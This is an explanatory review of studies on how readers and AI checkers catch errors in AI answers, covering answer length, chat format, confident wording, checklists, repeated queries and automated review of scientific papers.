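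Participants recognised 67.7% of the AI-supplied details they had never edited and 79.4% of those they had revised repeatedly. Editing may help people remember a detail, or they may edit the details they already care about. Mei and colleagues planted no errors, but someone who hasn't taken in the time of an event can't notice that it is wrong. The researchers also didn't compare details near the beginning with details near the end.

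### Longer explanations make people more confident

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that length affects judgment. In its main test of length, 179 people each read AI answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's answers, for example, were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long.

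People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one

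An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference between the two. In the standard signal detection model, these averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25, lower than the 0.39 of the medical trainees who judged ChatGPT's exam answers.

The probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When 122 other people read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was about 0.6. Most of the available information about the models' reliability was therefore missing from the explanations, or readers didn't pick it up.

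The experiment is less informative about errors that readers could have caught, because most participants lacked the knowledge to check answers to the exam questions. When they gave their own answers after seeing GPT-3.5's, they got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model. Across the exam questions, when participants rejected the AI's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the AI's was right 39% of the time. The results show that longer explanations reassure people who can't check an answer, but they don't show that longer explanations distract people who can.

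The longer explanations also contained more reasoning, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the arguments, since explanations can make wrong conclusions more persuasive. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to add text that contributes nothing to the argument.

### When length looks like quality

Oliveira and colleagues at the University of Aveiro describe how length can sway even people who are looking for faults. Three members of the team evaluated chatbot answers, and two others analysed their judgments. The evaluators tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One evaluator criticised an answer as too brief, although the analysts considered it clear and complete.

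Shorter answers weren't necessarily safer. Asked about bus passengers' rights when a trip is delayed, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, wrote 386. The analysts thought the quality of Gemini's answer didn't match its length, but Le Chat's shorter answer was based on the rules for flights.

In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes as if there had been one. None of the evaluators reported this.

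Denser tasks may not be the only reason the evaluators came to rely more on surface features. The researchers also changed the type of question and the evaluation form between rounds, and the evaluators may have grown tired. The study was qualitative, and its handful of evaluators all came from the team that ran it. It suggests how length might mislead readers, but it produced no detection rates and didn't measure how often this happens.

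### The same text as a chat reply or an encyclopedia entry

Readers may also judge the same words differently in a chat. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants got the same information from an online encyclopedia entry, a chatbot reply that appeared gradually on the screen, or a voice assistant. Half the texts were accurate, and half contained several factual errors or contradictions.

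Participants rated the credibility of accurate and inaccurate texts, and the gap between the two sets of ratings shows how well they told the texts apart. The table compares that gap with the gap for encyclopedia entries. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.

| Format | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Smaller gap (p < 0.001) | Smaller gap (p = 0.008) |
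| Chatbot reply | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Smaller gap (p = 0.029) |

There is fairly strong evidence that inaccuracies are harder to spot in a voice assistant's answers, perhaps because listeners can't go back over what they have heard. The evidence that they are also harder to spot in written chat replies comes mainly from the second experiment. Giving the format a familiar name, such as ChatGPT or Wikipedia, made no difference.

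Readers found the chatbot text about as easy to understand as the encyclopedia text and reported a similar amount of mental effort. But they felt more as if they were interacting with an intelligent being, and people who felt this also tended to find the information more credible. They may have assumed, as people usually do, that someone who answers a question is trying to tell the truth. However, the participants only watched the replies appear, and Anderl and colleagues measured how credible they found the information, not whether they identified particular errors.

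Format also affected credibility in a more recent study, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026). In it, 405 people in Poland rated four health texts. Two were false, including one claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The false texts seemed more credible as ChatGPT replies than as online articles, although the researchers had kept length and structure as similar as possible.

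People also found the false texts more credible when they appeared as forum posts, which suggests that the conversational format may matter more than whether an AI wrote the text. The study used only two false texts, so the size of the effect could depend heavily on their topics. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say which format they had seen, so the results apply to readers who noticed the format.

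Conversation doesn't always make people less critical. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), participants decided how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. They were more likely to mention that its grade was missing when it had been withheld in a conversation than in a listing on the review site Yelp. A pause in the conversation made them even more likely to mention it. AI answers that leave out a caveat seldom give such a signal, unless the user has asked about the missing point and the assistant avoids the question.

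### Does an error near the end escape more often?

No published experiment seems to have put the same error in different places in an AI answer and counted how many people caught it. In a 2026 benchmark of financial documents, AI models had the most trouble detecting errors in the middle. But models and people read so differently that this result is weak evidence about where people miss errors.

The claim that people miss more errors near the end is therefore an inference from where they look. It leaves out part of the calculation:

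chance of catching an error = chance of reading it × chance of noticing it once read

Suppose people read 90% of the early sentences in an answer and 50% of the late ones, and notice 40% of the errors they read. They would catch 36% of the early errors (0.9 × 0.4) and 20% of the late ones (0.5 × 0.4). But late errors might be easier to notice once read, because the reader knows more about the subject by then or the late statement contradicts an earlier one. If people noticed 72% of the late errors they read, they would catch 36% of the late errors too (0.5 × 0.72).

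A good test would put the same wrong figure near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical answers and show each version to different people. It would also need error-free versions, and eye tracking to separate the errors people never read from those they read and accepted. But moving a statement can change its role. A wrong fee may look like the main point of an answer in the opening sentence and like an afterthought in the last paragraph.

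Long answers can leave readers with more undetected errors even if position makes no difference, because they have more room for errors. Suppose 2% of an assistant's statements are wrong, independently of one another, and readers catch half of the errors whatever the length:

| Statements in the answer | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1 |
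| 40 | 55% | 0.4 |

Readers of the longer answer miss four times as many errors, even though they are just as alert. But shortening an answer may remove its caveats, as Copilot's short answers in the broadcasters' audit suggest.

### Confident wording makes readers report fewer errors

Park and colleagues tested tone in the same experiment that compared omissions, fabrications and contradictions. They changed a few words in each explanation to give it one of three tones. The versions hardly differed in length, so length can't explain the results.

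| Tone | Typical words | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "might", "perhaps", "seems" | 50.4% | 2.56 |
| Neutral | "likely", "suggests" | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| Confident | "definitely", "obvious", "without doubt" | 40.5% | 2.70 |

The researchers found that confident wording lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, after accounting for differences between scenarios. Readers' trust in the system barely changed.

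The paper calls the percentages in the third column detection rates, but they appear to include readers whose text had no error. The detection rates for the three kinds of error average 58%. Including the 15.5% false-alarm rate for error-free texts lowers the average to 48%, much closer to the figures in the table. Fewer false alarms could therefore explain some of the fall from 50.4% to 40.5%.

That leaves more than one explanation. Confident wording might make people worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, or it might only make them less willing to object. The following invented rates show that either could produce almost exactly the published percentages, assuming equal numbers of readers for error-free texts and for each kind of error:

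| Possible effect of confident wording | Tone | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers are less willing to object | Hedged | 61% | 17% | 1.2 |
| | Confident | 50% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Readers are worse at telling texts apart | Hedged | 62% | 15.5% | 1.3 |
| | Confident | 49% | 15.5% | 1.0 |

In both cases, the share of errors that readers catch is more than ten percentage points lower when the wording is confident. But the difference between the cases matters when choosing a remedy. If tone only changes how willing people are to object, hedging every answer would help them catch more errors but also make them doubt more correct answers.

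Tone had the strongest effect when the error was an omission. Readers may be more likely to ask what a conclusion depends on when they see a word such as "might" than when they see "definitely", which suggests that nothing is left to consider, but this explanation is speculative. The difference between kinds of error is also uncertain, because only about 67 readers saw each combination of tone and error.

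In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, the tone of an answer strongly affected how much people believed it. They were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure" and least confident after "I am not sure". This held for all three models and both types of question.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues put a direct statement of certainty at the start of an answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Park and colleagues scattered milder cues through an argument and asked whether people would trust the system to make similar judgments. Park's participants could also rely on their own moral views, while few people in the Steyvers study knew enough to judge the exam questions independently.

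Confident wording is common in AI explanations. Park and colleagues used an AI judge to examine explanations from six models and found expressions of certainty in roughly 35–50% of them and hedges in 24–48%. A confident tone does no harm if confident answers are more likely to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if tone did reflect reliability. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly. The wording helped them recognise an answer that was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

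## Which checks catch which kinds of error?

Each kind of error needs its own check. Looking up a cited source shows whether it was invented, redoing a sum catches many wrong numbers, and finding an omission requires a list of what the answer should cover. AI checkers can do much of this work, but omissions are the hardest errors for them to catch, too.

### Five checks on the loan answer

In the loan example, the borrower owes £10,000 at 7% interest, has savings that earn 3% and would pay a 5% fee to repay early. Keeping the loan is the better choice by £100. Five checks would expose different errors in the flawed versions of the answer:

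| Check | What it exposes | What it can leave uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each source | The invented Regulation 14, which no search will find | The wrong fee, the missing fee and the faulty comparison of 5% with 7% |
| Redo the sums | The 4% fee, because 4% of £10,000 is £400, not £500 | A wrong fee that the answer uses consistently, unless the borrower also opens the contract |
| Compare the answer with a list of possible costs | The missing fee | A fee that is mentioned but wrong |
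| Work out the answer independently | The faulty comparison, because keeping the loan costs £400 and repaying it costs £500 | A cost that the borrower also forgets |
| Ask the assistant again | Claims that change from one answer to the next | Errors that the assistant repeats |

Solving the problem independently catches the most kinds of error. A borrower who takes the fee from the contract and compares the two costs will also notice a wrong fee, and will know which half of a contradictory answer to believe. But a borrower who forgets the fee will calculate that keeping the loan costs £400 and repaying it costs nothing, which seems to confirm the bad advice to repay today.

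A correct calculation can also start from a made-up fact. If the fee really lapsed after six months, the borrower could wait until then, repay without a fee and lose only £200 in net interest. Under the actual contract, the same plan costs £700, £300 more than keeping the loan for the full year. It is therefore safer to list the possible costs and look each one up in the contract before doing the sum.

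### A list points people to errors they overlook

The best evidence on lists comes from the scientists who judged AI answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted 20 error patterns into seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and misread questions. The table shows how many of the ten scientists raised an error in their free comments and how many did so with the list. The second number appears to leave out scientists who had already raised the error:

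| Error | Scientists who raised it unprompted | Scientists who raised it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |
| Important references missing | 2 | 3 |
| A whole paper ignored | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The list helped most with invented citation details, which people can easily check but rarely think to. The size of that gain is uncertain because the paper's text names only five scientists who found such details with the list, not eight.

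Most of the scientists noticed without help when an answer missed the main point, because they had written the papers and already knew what a good answer should contain. One worried that other readers wouldn't know when the AI had ignored an important section. A list written by an expert might help those readers more than it helped the scientists, but the study didn't test this.

A list also covers only the errors its writers thought of. The researchers later added three kinds of fabrication that the scientists had raised in their free comments, including invented equations and false claims about how a technology works. The study had no error-free answers, so it can't show whether the list caused false alarms.

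### When a second answer disagrees with the first

Asking the same question twice is quick, but it exposes an error only if the assistant gives a different answer the second time. It would not have exposed the errors on the physics questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong every time.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when the answers differ. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants, who could not look anything up, gave their own answer, then read one, two or three short passages based on ChatGPT's replies. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others wrongly named Germany.

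The table covers participants whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of the passages:

| What the passages said | Right at first, switched to the AI's wrong answer | Wrong at first, switched to the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 18 of 19 (95%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Three passages, with one disagreeing | 11 of 16 (69%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

A dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so it doesn't seem to have helped them tell which answer was correct. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

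People who read two conflicting passages did better on comprehension questions than expected from the number of correct passages they saw. With three passages, conflict had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that a manageable amount of disagreement makes people read more carefully. But the experiment used only one question, and outside a laboratory people can respond to a disagreement by opening a source.

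A second answer may also reveal an omission. When the researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers, some pairs had the same main answer but different supporting details. So one reply about the loan might mention a fee that another leaves out. But if both leave it out, their agreement will make the bad advice look more reliable.

### Marked uncertainty and shorter answers

An assistant can also point out which parts of its answer need checking. In the experiment on choosing an SUV, more people chose correctly when uncertain measurements were marked in colour, because the colours drew attention to the figure that was wrong.

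This works only if the model is less certain of its errors than of its correct statements. It is also poorly suited to omissions, because when a fee is missing there are no words to mark. It suits flawed reasoning better but can still miss it. In the loan answer, a model could be rightly certain of both the 5% and the 7%, even though comparing them directly is a mistake.

In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, statistics learners used a chatbot that made errors. Shortening its replies helped them detect faulty logic. This makes sense, because a reader has to hold several steps in mind to see that one doesn't follow. But people who got shorter replies didn't consult other resources more often, so they could still miss a plausible wrong fact.

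The other version expressed uncertainty in every reply. People adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Readers can't use a warning attached to every answer to work out which answers are wrong. The researchers concluded that such signals need to be more credible. Like their earlier study, this one was only quasi-experimental.

### Teaching people where a model fails

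People could also learn in advance which questions a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants said whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. The session took up to 75 minutes.

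Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large, but it varied by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before training | Correct predictions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Everyone saw the same questions twice and received the training, so practice may also explain some of the improvement.

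People can predict a failure without avoiding its effects. In an earlier experiment with the same descriptions, training didn't increase the number of questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust the AI and still not know the answer.

The lessons also go out of date, and they may become less useful as models improve. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five topics, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o was wrong that often on only one topic, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Someone who had learned to avoid that topic would still have had no warning about the other 89%.

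### AI checkers do well when they have something to check

Another AI model might find errors that people overlook. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested this with 12 systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a change in the second decimal place to percentages that added up to more than 100.

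The table shows how many errors four of the systems caught in the astrophysics papers. All four had detailed instructions on what to check.

| System | Misreported sources | Wrong numbers | Mathematical errors | Other errors, such as contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
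| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% |

Writing and running short programs helped Claude catch more wrong numbers and mathematical errors. It could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it missed almost three quarters of the misreported sources. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve and read those papers, and it caught nearly half of the misreported sources. When asking an assistant to check its sources, it therefore helps to confirm that it has opened them.

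Retrieval made no clear difference for the machine learning papers, where Skepthical caught 53% of the misreported sources and the other three systems caught 58–60%. The researchers suspect the models already knew that literature well. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so its reading of sources may not explain its whole lead in astrophysics.

Detailed instructions helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report, and 37% with the detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 caught about 60% on those papers with the one-sentence request and hardly improved with the detailed instructions.

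For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in unaltered papers were clearly false. That figure doesn't measure how many sound papers drew a false alarm. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Of those raised by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an author could spend a lot of time on errors that don't exist.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower detection rates with two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of 145 errors planted in conference papers when asked for an ordinary review. A short instruction to cross-check figures and claims raised this to 22.2%. Alharbi had checked that each error was detectable, but at least nine were visible only in a chart or image, and half of the test conditions left out charts and images.

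A model that catches one kind of error may be useless for catching another. In ordinary reviews, Pixtral-Large caught about two thirds of invalid statistical claims, such as a result described as significant despite a p-value of 0.08. But neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the paper's tables show it rising.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the percentages don't describe today's best AI checkers. The audits also leave out a major kind of error. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reviewer could point to on the page. They excluded problems such as missing controls because those problems seldom have a clear right answer.

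### AI checkers also struggle with omissions

Park and colleagues tested whether AI models could catch errors, including omissions, in the same flawed moral explanations that people had read. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small, freely downloadable models. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 50–88% of fabrications and 70–94% of contradictions. The three commercial models are no longer current.

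How well an AI judge did depended heavily on its instructions:

| Instruction | Omissions caught | Fabrications caught | Contradictions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for "a factual or logical error" | 31% | 82% | 75% | 20% |
| Look for any of three kinds of error, with definitions | 79% | 99% | 98% | 20% |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 80% | 82% | 50% |

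With the first instruction, which matches the question people answered, both the judge and human readers were worst at spotting omissions. The judge's sensitivity to them (d′) was 0.35, compared with 0.75 for people. The judge was about as good as people at spotting contradictions and somewhat better at spotting fabrications.

Giving the judge definitions raised its d′ for omissions to 1.65 without adding false alarms. With the third instruction, to look for missing premises, it caught still more omissions but also objected to half of the sound explanations, so its d′ fell to 1.28. Suppose 10 explanations in 100 have a missing step. With definitions, the judge would catch about eight of them and raise 18 false alarms. With the third instruction, it would catch nine and raise 45. Someone would have to examine 27 more sound explanations to find one more omission.

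Running the same check several times didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, Park and colleagues ran it five times on each text, and the AI checker identified omissions in 28.4% of the attempts. If every omission had been equally hard to find and the attempts had been independent, five attempts would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once (1 − 0.716⁵). They caught 42%, so the AI checker kept missing the same ones.

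### Extra entries and missing entries in an answer key

The moral explanations leave some doubt about whether a missing step was an error. An answer key can provide a clearer test, because each entry either belongs or doesn't. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models keys meant to list every word with a certain meaning. They had added two wrong words to some keys and deleted two correct words from others. The models could add or remove entries.

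| Model | Added words caught | Deleted words restored | Unneeded words added to each complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught added words six or seven times as often as they restored deleted ones. The largest model restored more, but mainly by suggesting far more words, most of which weren't needed. A few of those suggestions may have been reasonable, since the dictionary the researchers used doesn't list every synonym.

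To rule out that problem, they gave GPT-5.1 a list of all 15 candidate words and a rule with a definite answer, such as whether a word contains a double letter. It caught 94% of the added words and 64% of the deleted ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for deleted ones, and the 9 could be due to chance.

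These models are no longer current either, and the researchers mostly tested them without step-by-step reasoning. On a related task, GPT-5.1 was much better at judging whether a word fitted a rule than at listing all the words that did, but this gap almost disappeared when it could reason first.

That remedy works when a clear rule determines what belongs on the list. No such rule identifies every cost that matters to a borrower, so an AI's list of costs may have the same gap as its advice. The fee schedule in the loan contract is a better place to start. The borrower can then ask the assistant about each cost in turn. Chen and colleagues found that models handle questions about individual items more easily than they produce a complete list.

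### Would a reader and an AI checker miss the same omissions?

An imperfect AI checker can still help if it catches errors the reader misses. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people missed 61% of omissions, and the AI judge missed 69% when given the same question. If they missed errors independently, 42% of omissions would escape both (0.61 × 0.69). With definitions, the judge missed only 21%, which would reduce the share escaping both to 13% (0.61 × 0.21).

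Both figures are probably too low, because some missing steps are likely to be hard for everyone to notice. The calculation also assumes that the reader acts on every correct warning. With definitions, the judge still objected to one in five sound explanations, and a reader who has dismissed several false alarms may also dismiss a correct warning about a missing fee.
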